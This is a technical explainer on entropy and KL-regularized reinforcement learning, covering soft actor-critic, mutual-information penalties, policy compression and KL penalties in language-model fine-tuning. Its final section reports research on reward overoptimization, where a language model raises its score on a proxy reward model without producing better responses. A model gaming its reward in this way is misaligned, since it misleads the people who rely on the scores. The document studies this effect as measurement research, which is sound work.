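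1. Draw an action from the policy and store the resulting transition in a replay memory.
2. Draw a batch of transitions from the memory. For each next state s′, draw an action a′ from the current policy and compute the critic target r + γ( Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ).
3. Adjust the critic toward this target.
4. Adjust the policy to lower the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) over states from the memory and fresh actions from the policy.
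5. Raise α if the policy's average entropy is below a preset target H̄, and lower it if the entropy is above.
6. Move the slowly changing copy of the critic, which supplies the Q-values in step 2, a little toward the current critic.

The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which counteracts the overestimation that G-learning also addresses. In step 4, the quantity being minimized equals, up to a constant, α times the KL divergence of π from the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). The policy is usually a Gaussian whose mean and spread the network outputs. Writing each action as a function of the state and random noise lets the gradient pass from the critic, through the action, into the policy.

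Step 5 comes from maximizing return subject to the constraint that average entropy is at least H̄, with α as the Lagrange multiplier. The loss for α is α(H − H̄), where H is the current average entropy, so gradient descent changes α in proportion to H̄ − H. Haarnoja and colleagues constrained the average so that the policy could be precise in some states and random in others.

In the 2018 simulations, soft actor-critic matched the other methods on easy tasks and beat them on hard ones. DDPG made no progress on a four-legged robot called Ant or on two versions of a humanoid. The automatic temperature worked across all the tasks without separate tuning. A real four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, then managed a slope, wooden blocks and stairs. A robotic hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours from camera images, or in three hours when given the valve's position.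 Haarnoja and colleagues cite an earlier result in which proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, took 7.4 hours to learn the task with the position given.

### Reasons for the bonus

Soft Q-learning's results in the maze and on the snake support the claim that the entropy bonus improves exploration, since the runs without it often settled on the first option that worked. But the bonus ignores what the agent doesn't yet know, which is why soft Q-learning failed on large DeepSea grids. Random actions can also leave most places unvisited. For example, a mouse that steps left or right with equal probability in a long corridor has maximum action entropy, but after 100 steps it is typically only about 10 squares from its start.

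*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) addresses this by maximizing the entropy of the state-action pairs the agent visits, instead of the entropy of its actions in each state. The method computes the exploration policy from the environment's transition probabilities. It includes a KL penalty but repeatedly replaces the reference with the latest policy, so at convergence the two are identical and the penalty is zero, however structured the exploration has become.

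Another argument is that entropy makes optimization smoother. A nearly deterministic policy rarely tries its alternatives, so its gradient carries little information about them. Suppose a mouse has learned to step toward the cheese only 1% of the time, and its policy is a softmax with one adjustable parameter. The gradient of its return is 0.020. An entropy bonus at α = 1.443 adds 0.066 in the same direction, so the policy improves more than four times as fast. However, if the mouse stepped toward the cheese 99% of the time, the bonus would push it away from the cheese just as strongly.

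Robustness is the third common reason, and for a single decision we can derive it directly. The average of log(q/π0) under π is greatest when q = π, so

E[r] − α KL(π‖π0) = min E_π[ r(a) − α log( q(a)/π0(a) ) ], where the minimum is over distributions q

We can read q as the choice of an adversary who alters the rewards. The adversary lowers the reward of any action that is more likely under q than under π0, and must raise the rewards of other actions to compensate. The soft-optimal policy has the best guaranteed return against this adversary. At α = 1.443, the worst alteration for the 80% mouse makes both steps worth 0.322, so that is its guaranteed return. If a mouse always steps toward the cheese, the adversary can lower the reward for that step to 0, which leaves the mouse with a return of 0.

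The guarantee covers only alterations of this kind. If the cheese's reward falls from 1 to 0.5 and a step away still gives a reward of -1, the always-correct mouse gets 0.5 and the 80% mouse averages 0.2. In a single decision, a change in the dynamics matters only if it changes the value of an action, so the guarantee also covers dynamics that alter those values within the same limits. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine for the general claim that maximum entropy methods solve robust versions of control problems.

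The walking robot is weaker evidence. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute its success on slopes and stairs to the entropy bonus, but they report no comparison with a robot trained without one.

### Tasks that need precision

Zhang and colleagues argue that the entropy bonus can lead training to a bad policy even after unlimited experience. In their toy example, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, the agent earns +1 if its next number falls between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it always gets −1.

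The best policy goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. That range is only a tenth of the available actions, so choosing uniformly within it incurs an information penalty of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. At α = 1, the good state is worth 1 − 2.303, or −1.303, while the bad state is worth −1 with no information penalty. The exact soft-optimal policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse because its Gaussian policy converged to the middle of the wrong half. PPO, without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

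In this example the good state becomes more valuable again once α is below about 0.87. Scaling up the rewards would have the same effect. But Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given α, adding extra states to any task with continuous actions can make the maximum entropy policy arbitrarily bad without changing the return-maximizing policy. The theorem is about constructed tasks, so we can't infer from it how often real tasks have this structure.

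In their experiments, soft actor-critic with α fixed at 0.2 did worse than PPO at driving a car fast along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping. On the quadrotor, it learned quickly with simplified dynamics but always failed with realistic ones. Tuning α automatically helped on some of the tasks that needed precision, but soft actor-critic still didn't beat PPO on them.

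Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the bonus caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy term. At one moment when the car was about to leave its path, the ordinary critic gave the highest value to braking and steering back, while the soft critic gave it to an action that took the car further off. They then modified the algorithm to use the ordinary critic wherever the two critics' estimates differed greatly, and performance improved on both the car and the quadrotor. Because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, this is much better evidence that the bonus caused the failures.

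The same distortion helped in other tasks. The simulated hopper found a better gait by leaning forward into a risky position to which the ordinary critic assigned a low value. PPO, by contrast, got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight toward the goal brought immediate reward.

### Reward scale, time steps and units

If a fixed temperature α is too large for the scale of the rewards, the policy stays close to random and its return barely improves. If α is too small, entropy collapses early in training, and different runs may settle on different solutions. The right value can also change during training, because rewards usually grow as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues introduced automatic temperature tuning for this reason.

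The length of a time step also changes the balance between the task reward and the entropy bonus. Suppose a robot earns one unit of reward per second, its policy has an entropy of one nat at each step, and α is 0.1. At 10 steps per second, the bonus adds one unit per second, equal to the task reward. At 100 steps per second, it adds ten. If a designer makes the controller faster without lowering α, the robot may therefore stop doing its task well.

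Continuous actions raise a further problem, because their entropy depends on the units. It is the average of −log of a probability density, and a density can exceed one. The entropy of a uniform choice within a range of width w is ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. Consider a car that steers uniformly within the middle tenth of a range of 60 degrees:

| Description of the same steering | Entropy (nats) | KL from uniform (nats) |
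|---|---|---|
| Range scaled to run from −1 to 1 | −1.609 | 2.303 |
| Radians | −2.256 | 2.303 |
| Degrees | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Degrees, with an allowed range of 120 | 1.792 | 2.996 |

The KL divergence is never negative and doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the limits of the range. Doubling the range adds ln 2 to the divergence even though the car never uses the extra room, much as an extra button changed the mouse's divergence. A published entropy for continuous actions is therefore hard to interpret without both the units and the limits.

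When the entropy is negative, the bonus also becomes a penalty at every step. With the range scaled from −1 to 1, the car loses 1.609α per step and can gain by ending the episode early. With the range in degrees, it gains 1.792α per step and can benefit from prolonging the episode. If a policy ends episodes oddly early or late, the designer can test whether the entropy bonus is responsible by replacing it with the KL penalty. The KL penalty never adds reward, although it still favours shorter episodes when acting precisely incurs a large penalty.

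### Policies with more than one peak

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't represent a soft-optimal policy that goes left or right around an obstacle but not through it. Recent methods replace the Gaussian with diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small changes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FLAG*, note that backpropagating through all these changes can be numerically unstable. They also note that the main alternative samples many actions and weights them by their value, but with many action dimensions, few of the samples are useful.

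FLAG adds a little Gaussian noise to each action the flow produces. It samples near that action, averages the samples with more weight on the valuable ones, and trains the flow to output the improved action. On the four-goal problem from 2017, it learned to reach all the goals with only two samples per update, while comparable methods failed with eight or fewer. On simulated control tasks with many action dimensions, Kim and colleagues report that FLAG achieved the best results among maximum entropy methods with flexible policies.

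The entropy of these policies is harder to measure. After FLAG adds the noise, the probability of an action has no closed form, so the algorithm replaces the policy's entropy with its cross-entropy against the flow without noise. The cross-entropy equals the true entropy plus the KL divergence between the two policies, so it never underestimates the entropy, and an information cost calculated from it is never too high. Kim and colleagues show that the gap shrinks as the noise decreases, and they keep the noise small. They describe another method, DIME, as optimizing a lower bound on the entropy, which would err in the opposite direction. The two methods could therefore appear to have different information costs only because their entropies are estimated differently.

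### What an entropy target does to the measured cost

When automatic temperature tuning holds a policy's average entropy at H̄, its average KL divergence from a uniform reference is log k − H̄ per step for k discrete actions. For continuous actions, the logarithm of the action range's volume replaces log k. The designer chooses the action space and the entropy target before training. A robot with six joints, actions between −1 and 1, and an entropy target of −6 nats would have a divergence of 6 ln 2 + 6, or 10.16 nats per step, and about 5,080 nats over 500 steps, whether it learned to walk or to wave a leg.

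The mouse shows how little the average then depends on what the policy does. With two actions and an entropy target of 0.500 nats, different rewards give these results:

| Reward | Learned behaviour | Cost (nats) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 for reaching or missing the cheese | 80% toward the cheese | 0.193 | 1.443 |
| ±100 for reaching or missing the cheese | 80% toward the cheese | 0.193 | 144.3 |
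| ±1 for going left or right | 80% left | 0.193 | 1.443 |

The penalty is the same for a mouse that tracks the cheese and one that ignores it. α depends on the task only through how much return another nat would bring, so it doesn't distinguish the two mice either.

The target doesn't always fix the policy's entropy exactly. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the constraint to be tight in most cases, because the policy with the highest return is usually deterministic. If there is cheese on both sides, however, the mouse can act at random without lowering its return. Then α falls to zero, and the entropy can stay anywhere above the target. Some versions also change the target during training. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) includes such a schedule in its standard form of the algorithm, so for that version we would compare the measured entropy with the target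 at the end of training.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a temperature update that averages entropy over states from the replay memory, many of which come from older policies. The final policy may visit other states, so its KL divergence from uniform in new episodes can differ from the value the entropy target implies. Evaluation can introduce a larger mismatch. Haarnoja and colleagues tested soft actor-critic by always taking the policy's mean action, which makes the policy deterministic. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy's KL divergence from uniform is infinite, so its return shouldn't be paired with the finite divergence of the random policy it came from.

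Even when the average KL divergence from a uniformly random policy is fixed, its distribution over states can still be informative. Suppose the mouse takes half its steps in an empty room where nothing is at stake, and the entropy target is still 0.500 nats. The mouse acts at random in the empty room, so its divergence there is zero. To bring the average entropy down to the target, training lowers α to about 0.87, and the mouse now steps toward the cheese 91% of the time when there is some. The divergence still averages 0.193 nats per step, but it is 0.385 nats at each step where the cheese is present.

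## Charging only for information about the state

An entropy bonus penalizes a policy both for favoring some actions on average and for responding to the state. When a KL penalty uses the policy's own average action distribution p(a) as its reference, only the second penalty remains, and its average over states is the mutual information I(S;A).

### The value-information curve

The value-information curve gives the least information with which a policy can reach each level of return. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese with probability p, averaged over the two locations. The cheese's location has an uncertainty of ln 2. If we know which way the mouse went and whether it succeeded, we know where the cheese was. The mouse's action alone therefore leaves at most H(p) of uncertainty about the location, where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. This gives

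I(S;A) ≥ ln 2 − H(p)

A mouse that is equally accurate on both sides reaches this minimum of 0.193 nats. One that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, also succeeds 80% of the time overall but uses 0.274 nats.

The mouse's return is 2p − 1. A small increase in p raises the return by twice that amount and the required information by ln(p/(1−p)) times that amount, so the slope of the curve is ½ ln(p/(1−p)) nats per unit of return. The soft-optimal mouse has p = 1/(1 + exp(−2/α)), and substituting this gives a slope of exactly 1/α, the inverse price. The last column of the table shows how the curve changes if the cheese is on the left 70% of the time:

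| Success rate | Return | Slope (1/α) | Least information, cheese evenly placed (nats) | Least information, cheese 70% on the left (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.424 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.110 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.099 | 0.368 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.693 | 0.611 |

When the cheese is more often on the left, the mouse can get a return of 0.4 without any information by always going left. The second curve is therefore flat up to that return, and then has the slopes in the table. If the penalty per unit of information is above 2.36 (the inverse of 0.424), looking for the cheese adds less to the return than it incurs in penalty, so the mouse always goes left.

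A heavy penalty therefore has a different effect here than under a uniform reference, where the mouse would move at random and get a return of 0. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, found the same difference in a 16-by-16 grid with a goal in one corner. Under heavy penalties, the values with a uniform reference approached those of an agent acting at random, while the values with the agent's own average policy as the reference approached those of the best policy that ignores the state.

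### The Blahut-Arimoto procedure

The one-step formula gives the best policy for a given reference, but here the reference depends on the policy. The Blahut-Arimoto procedure, which comes from rate-distortion theory, solves this by alternating between two steps:

1. Compute the average action distribution of the current policy: p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s), where the sum runs over states.
2. Compute the best policy for that average: π(a|s) = p(a) exp( r(s,a)/α ) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one.

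In the example where the mouse's cheese is on the left 70% of the time, let α = 1.443 and let the initial average be 50% left. Step 2 then gives a mouse that is 80% accurate on both sides, so it goes left 62% of the time. With 62% as the new reference, the mouse goes left 87% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 29% when it is on the right, which raises the average to 69%. The average settles at 83%, where the mouse goes left 95% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 56% when it is on the right. It still succeeds 80% of the time overall, but it uses 0.110 nats of information, compared with 0.164 for the mouse that was 80% accurate on both sides.

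Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the procedure converges when the rewards, the values of future states and the state probabilities are all fixed. For the mouse with this penalty weight, the shortfall from the optimum, averaged over the first M rounds, is at most 1/M. The starting policy has to give every action some probability, because an action that starts at zero stays there. The bound is tightest when the starting policy is uniform.

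### When the policy affects which states it visits

In a task with many steps, this guarantee no longer holds. The average p(a) combines the policy's behaviour in all states, so the best update for one state depends on what the policy does in the others. As Leibfried and Grau-Moya note, the usual convergence proofs for value iteration don't apply, because they rely on updating each state independently. The state probabilities p(s) also change with the policy.

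The procedure can then settle on a poor solution. In the earlier corridor of three squares with cheese at both ends, each step costs 1, and we set α = 1. A mouse that starts in the middle and always goes left reaches the cheese in two steps. The mutual information between its position and its action is zero, so its total cost is 2. But if we start the procedure from a fair average, the symmetry of the corridor keeps the average fair in every round. The mouse then has to respond to its position, going left in the left square and right in the right square, and its total cost is 2.62. If the starting average favours one side even slightly, the tilt grows each round until the mouse always goes that way. The uniform start therefore fails here, although it has the best guarantee for a single decision.

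An agent can also lower its penalty by changing where it goes. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, point out that an agent can learn to prefer states where its decisions require few bits, and can use past information to avoid looking at new observations. In the grid worlds of Archer and colleagues, an agent that bumps into a wall loses only a step. As the penalty on information grows, the agent relies more on walls to guide it, and corners become relatively easy to reach. If bumping into walls carried its own penalty, corners would become harder to reach instead. An agent that slides along a wall to its goal may be pursuing the goal as persistently as one that steers itself there, but the penalty doesn't count the guidance it gets from the wall.

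### Information-to-go

Tishby and Polani deal with the changing state probabilities by weighting all states equally and computing p(a) from those fixed weights. They also extend the charge to the whole agent-environment system. They motivate this by analogy with codes. If every junction in a maze were a roundabout, where the only options are to take the next exit or keep going round, any route would be a string of binary decisions. The length of the shortest string between two places would then measure how complex it is to get from one to the other.

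Information-to-go extends this idea to random environments and policies. Let K(s,a) be the information-to-go after the agent takes action a in state s, and let u(s′) be the uniform distribution over states. Then

K(s,a) = E[ log( P(s′|s,a)/u(s′) ) + log( π(a′|s′)/p(a′) ) + K(s′,a′) ]

The first term is the environment's response, measured by how precisely the action determines the next state. The second is the agent's own decision, measured against its average behaviour. The recursion has the same form as the Bellman equation, so Tishby and Polani add the two equations and solve them by combining value iteration with Blahut-Arimoto. K(s,a) starts from an action the agent has already taken, so it leaves out the agent's first decision.

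The environment term can be much larger than the decision term. In a maze of 100 squares where every move succeeds, it adds ln 100, or 4.605 nats, at each step, whichever move the agent chooses. If a move leads to either of two squares with equal probability, the term falls to ln 50, or 3.912 nats. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to prefer actions with unpredictable results, and this reason is unrelated to how much information the agent uses to choose.

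The environment term also works as a charge for time. Suppose the count stops when the agent reaches the goal, each step costs 1, and the agent takes T steps with a decision cost of D nats. The total in the 100-square maze is

T + α( 4.605 T + D ) = (1 + 4.605 α) T + α D

Dividing by the coefficient of T shows that the agent behaves as if the penalty on its decisions were α/(1 + 4.605α), which never exceeds 1/4.605, or about 0.217 steps per nat, however large α gets. Archer and colleagues report that policies optimized for both terms prefer short routes and remain substantially goal-directed even when the penalty on information is very large, and this limit helps explain why. They therefore keep only the decision term in their own measure.

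Tishby and Polani tested the method in a small maze, with the agent and the target starting in opposite corners and a reward of −1 for each step. As they allowed more information-to-go, the routes became shorter. When the information penalty was high, the policy was almost a random walk, which reached the target eventually. This differs from what Archer and colleagues describe, and it would make sense if the count continued after arrival, because the environment term would then be the same for every policy. When the penalty was very low, the method chose the policy with the least information-to-go among those that took a shortest route. Ordinary planning algorithms don't use that criterion to choose between shortest routes. The calculation settled on a single policy at every nonzero penalty they tried, although they did not prove that it always would.

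For a given reward, the environment that minimizes the combined cost gives each next state a probability proportional to u(s′) exp(r/α), so rewarding outcomes are more likely. All information about the future is then relevant to reward. In any other environment, some of the information-to-go may concern events that don't affect the agent's return.

### Leaving out the environment

Tishby later worked with other colleagues on a measure that Archer and colleagues call InfoRL, which penalizes only the agent's decisions. Its reference is uniform, so it again penalizes habit. Suppose the goal is in the upper right corner of an open grid and the agent flips a fair coin at each step to decide between moving up and moving right. Until the agent reaches a wall, the InfoRL penalty is ln 2 nats per step, because the agent never uses the other two directions. The penalty for the same steps is zero when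 measured against an average that is also half up and half right.

InfoRL makes the calculation much easier, because the reference stays the same while the policy changes. Tishby and Polani also cite a statistical argument that policies with a small divergence from a prior have the tightest bound on how much the reward can vary between episodes. But a tight bound doesn't guarantee a high reward, since the reward also varies little when an agent reliably fails.

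Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, propose a charge based on directed information, which respects the order of events. At each step, it compares the policy with the best prediction of the action from the previous state and action:

Σₜ E[ log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / p(aₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) ) ]

The prediction in the denominator averages the policy over the states that might have followed. The penalty therefore covers only what the agent couldn't have predicted and learns from the new state. If wind blows the mouse to the left or right of the cheese with equal probability and the mouse steps back toward the cheese, that step adds 0.693 nats. If the wind always blows the mouse to the left, the step adds nothing.

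In a maze without randomness, the previous state and action determine the current state. Every policy therefore has zero directed information after the first step, whether it heads for the cheese or a dead end. Tiomkin and Tishby suggest that an agent's processor should be able to handle at least the minimum rate of directed information needed for the highest return on a task. In the maze this minimum is zero, although the agent still has to store its route or work it out. Directed information measures how much an agent reacts to surprises, so it could distinguish a robot that corrects for disturbances from one that replays a fixed sequence. It would not detect any goal-directed planning that the robot did before it started moving.

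The published method also needs a correction because its solution sets the prediction in the denominator to a uniform distribution over actions, which would turn the information penalty back into an entropy penalty. The prediction that minimizes the information penalty is the policy's average over next states.

### Mutual information on Atari

In Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, the aim is better learning, and the processing cost of a decision is secondary. A uniform reference encourages the agent to keep trying all its actions equally, including those that are rarely useful. Their algorithm, MIRL, learns the average action distribution along with the Q network:

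1. Take the most probable action under the current policy, which is proportional to p(a) exp(Q(s,a)/α). A small fraction of the time, draw an action from p(a) instead.
2. Store the transition in a replay memory, and move p(a) slightly toward the policy's action probabilities in the current state.
3. Every four steps, draw a batch of transitions and adjust the Q network toward r + γα log Σ p(a′) exp(Q(s′,a′)/α).
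4. Move 1/α toward the inverse of the Q network's loss, so that the price falls as the estimates improve.

Grau-Moya and colleagues first compared MIRL with Q-learning and soft Q-learning in two grid worlds, with ten runs each. MIRL clearly learned faster in a corridor of 3 by 20 squares with the goal at the right-hand end, where moving right is almost always correct. In the other, an 8-by-8 grid, the agent had to move left exactly once to reach the goal. MIRL did about as well as the other methods there, so needing a rare action didn't put it at a disadvantage. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that MIRL might do worse if the rare action usually brought a large penalty, because the action's probability under p(a) could become so low that the agent never tried it in the right place.

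They then trained agents on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps per game. They compared MIRL with DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, and with soft Q-learning under the same kind of schedule for the penalty weight. On their scale, random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. MIRL's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than DQN's. It matched soft Q-learning's final score in about half as many steps, and DQN's in about a fifth as many.

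| Best score during training | DQN | Soft Q-learning | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over 19 games | 356% | 389% | 413% |
| Games with the highest score | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Up N Down | 183% | 231% | 394% |
| Seaquest | 22% | 36% | 65% |
| Alien | 102% | 51% | 40% |

Every method scored above 2,100% on Boxing, which raises all three means considerably, so the count of games is more informative. MIRL's advantage could come from its exploration, which draws on p(a), or from how it computes values. Grau-Moya and colleagues gave soft Q-learning the same exploration method and tested it on eight games. It improved slightly but remained well behind MIRL, so most of the advantage comes from how MIRL computes values.

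These results show that learning the reference helps training, but they are much weaker evidence of how much information the trained agents need. As in G-learning, the weight on the information penalty keeps changing, so the final policy doesn't correspond to any one trade-off between return and information. The agent also doesn't follow the soft policy in the equations, because it normally takes the most probable action. Suppose the soft policy steps toward the cheese 80% of the time, which gives an I(S;A) of 0.193 nats. If the agent takes the most probable action 95% of the time and otherwise draws from a fair p(a), it steps toward the cheese 97.5% of the time, and I(S;A) rises to 0.576 nats.

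### Mutual information in continuous control

Leibfried and Grau-Moya extend the method to continuous actions. Their algorithm, MIRACLE, has the structure of soft actor-critic but replaces the implied uniform reference with a learned average. After each step in the environment, it makes two kinds of update:

1. Train a network to reproduce the distribution of recent actions without receiving the state. The network turns random noise into a distribution over actions, and the algorithm averages over 20 noise samples to estimate p(a).
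2. Update the value networks and the policy much as soft actor-critic does, with log( π(a|s)/p(a) ) in place of log π(a|s).

Unlike the KL divergence from a uniform policy, the mutual information between state and action doesn't change when the range of allowed actions widens but the policy never uses the added actions. It is still typically infinite for a deterministic policy whose actions vary continuously with the state.

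Leibfried and Grau-Moya tested MIRACLE on eight simulated control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to running with a humanoid, with ten runs per task. Their versions of MIRACLE and soft actor-critic used the same fixed penalty coefficient and differed only in the reference distribution, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. MIRACLE consistently did better on the simpler tasks. Results on the more complex ones were mixed, with a large improvement on the four-legged Ant. Measured by the best score reached so far instead of the current score, MIRACLE was clearly ahead on five of the eight tasks. One of the ten Ant runs lost much of its reward after about 800,000 steps while the others kept improving. Leibfried and Grau-Moya suggest that MIRACLE's penalty can hold learning back because it favours actions close to past ones, which may not be the actions the task needs.

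### Errors in the average

All these methods need an estimate p̂(a) of the average. An incorrect estimate makes the measured information too high by KL( p ‖ p̂ ), which follows from the identity that separates state dependence from habit. Suppose the cheese is on the left 90% of the time and the mouse always finds it. The mutual information between the cheese's location and the mouse's action is 0.325 nats. If half the replay buffer comes from an earlier period when the mouse moved at random, the buffer's average is 70% left. The mouse's penalty measured against this average is 0.441 nats, which is 36% too high. A policy that is still changing quickly can therefore appear to use more information than it does.

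MIRACLE reduces this error by learning the average from a separate buffer of recent actions. This buffer holds 1,000 to 50,000 actions, depending on the task, while the main buffer holds up to a million transitions. The 20 noise samples add another upward error, because the logarithm of an average over a few samples tends to be too low. MIRL uses a running average instead of a buffer. In the game Road Runner, this average settled during training, but in Seaquest it was still changing after 50 million steps.

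The measured information is an upper bound only if the states come from the current policy. A replay buffer also contains states that older policies visited, so the measurement can be too high or too low. Suppose the mouse has learned to stay in a room where the cheese is always on the left. Its mutual information there is zero, but a buffer full of states from a room with cheese on either side could give 0.693 nats. If the mouse instead moved from the first room to the second, a buffer full of states from the first would make the measurement too low. For a trained policy, we can avoid this by estimating both the average and the divergence only from new episodes.

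### Policy compression and reaction time

Cognitive scientists use the same mathematics to describe people. They call I(S;A) policy complexity, and policy compression is the idea that people simplify their behaviour to keep it low. If policy complexity measures a real demand on mental processing, people should take longer over decisions that require more of it.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, cite William Hick's 1952 experiments in support of a penalty on policy complexity. Hick found that people's average response time rose roughly in proportion to the information needed to choose a response. If a person has to press a different key for each of k equally likely lights and makes no mistakes, I(S;A) is ln k, so each doubling of the number of lights adds ln 2. This fits the penalty, but the entropy of the responses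 is also ln k, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two matters. A better test would add lights without adding keys. If every light requires the same key, I(S;A) stays at zero and the theory predicts no delay, however many lights there are.

Wu and Sims build a learning model called MI-SARSA around this cost. SARSA is a standard algorithm that updates its value estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. MI-SARSA subtracts α log( π(a|s)/p(a) ) from each reward and keeps a running average of past actions as p(a). It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a second temperature. For a single decision, the learned policy is

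π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(α/(α+τ)) exp( r(s,a)/(α+τ) )

This is the best policy under two penalties, one weighted by α for departing from the agent's average policy and one weighted by τ for departing from the uniform policy. Unless τ is very small, the model therefore doesn't find the exact value-information curve, and its policies can use more information than they need to achieve their return.

The experiments tested the model in two grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole or off a cliff. Agents trained for 1,000 episodes with weights on the information penalty from 0 to 5, with 50 runs at each weight. Higher weights led to simpler policies and lower returns, as the theory predicts.

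Wu and Sims define the model's reaction time in each state as a constant plus the KL divergence from p(a) in that state, so their finding that simpler policies react faster follows from the definition. They acknowledge that they chose the formula's two constants arbitrarily and didn't fit the model to human data. The simulations do show that the model predicts delays mostly near holes, near the goal and along the narrow path above the cliff, where mistakes have serious consequences.

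These predictions partly reflect how rare an action is. The shortest safe route in Cliff Walking goes up once, right eleven times and down once. If the agent follows it exactly, each step to the right has a divergence of 0.167 nats, even though a wrong step there could send it off the cliff. The first and last steps have a divergence of 2.565 nats each, because the agent moves up only once and down only once. People may well respond faster when they repeat a common action, but an experiment would have to vary danger and rarity separately to find out which slows them down. Even a clear result for people wouldn't show that I(S;A) measures processing in a neural network.

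Wu and Sims also tested how well the agents adapt by moving each one through a series of 20 related grids, with 100 episodes in each. Agents with a low information penalty lost more reward when the grid changed than those with a high penalty, but reached higher returns by the end of each grid. Wu and Sims interpret this as a trade-off between specialization and robustness. However, they measure robustness by the drop in return, and an agent whose return is already low has less to lose. At the highest penalties, the return sometimes rose after a change because the agents were still learning slowly when the previous grid ended. Showing that compression helps an agent adapt would require the compressed agent to get more reward than the others just after the change.

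## Fine-tuning language models under a KL penalty

A language model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or part of one) at a time. When developers fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, the reference π0 is usually the model before this training. We can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, or treat the whole response as a single action. The information cost is the same either way, as it is for any trajectory. Unless the model uses tools or waits for a user's reply, each token determines the next state, so the one-step formula gives the soft-optimal policy π⋆ over whole responses.

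In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the pretrained model as a prior and the reward as evidence for updating it. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward gives only the highest-scoring response, however varied the pretrained model was. They call this distribution collapse and point out that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. They cite reports of less fluent and less varied text from translation, summarization and dialogue systems.

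Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, because maximizing reward without the KL term ruins the model, and some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Their Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, so a developer could skip fine-tuning and sample from π⋆ by drawing responses from π0 and rejecting some of them, as in the search procedure of Ortega and colleagues. But the Bayesian reading doesn't determine α, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it gives little guidance on such choices.

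### Where recipes keep the penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) this way, using PPO for the fine-tuning and subtracting the KL penalty from the reward.

Recipes for training reasoning models often replace the reward model with a program that checks answers to mathematics or coding problems, but they differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt and adds a KL penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes another recipe, DAPO, which drops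 the penalty to let the model explore and to save memory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) adds that critics of the penalty find it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. A compromise is to exempt only the tokens that matter most for exploration from the penalty.

When a model is trained without the penalty, we can still measure its KL divergence from its starting point. Most of what researchers know about how this divergence relates to reward began with such training runs.

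### Reward overoptimization

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a policy can score higher without giving better responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

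They used two optimization methods. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original model is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. A mouse that draws two random steps and keeps the better one reaches the cheese 75% of the time. Its divergence from a fair choice is 0.131 nats, although the formula gives 0.193. With right-or-wrong rewards, where ties are common, the formula can therefore overstate the cost.

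Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from its starting level, follows

- d( a − b d ) for best-of-n
- d( a − b log d ) for reinforcement learning

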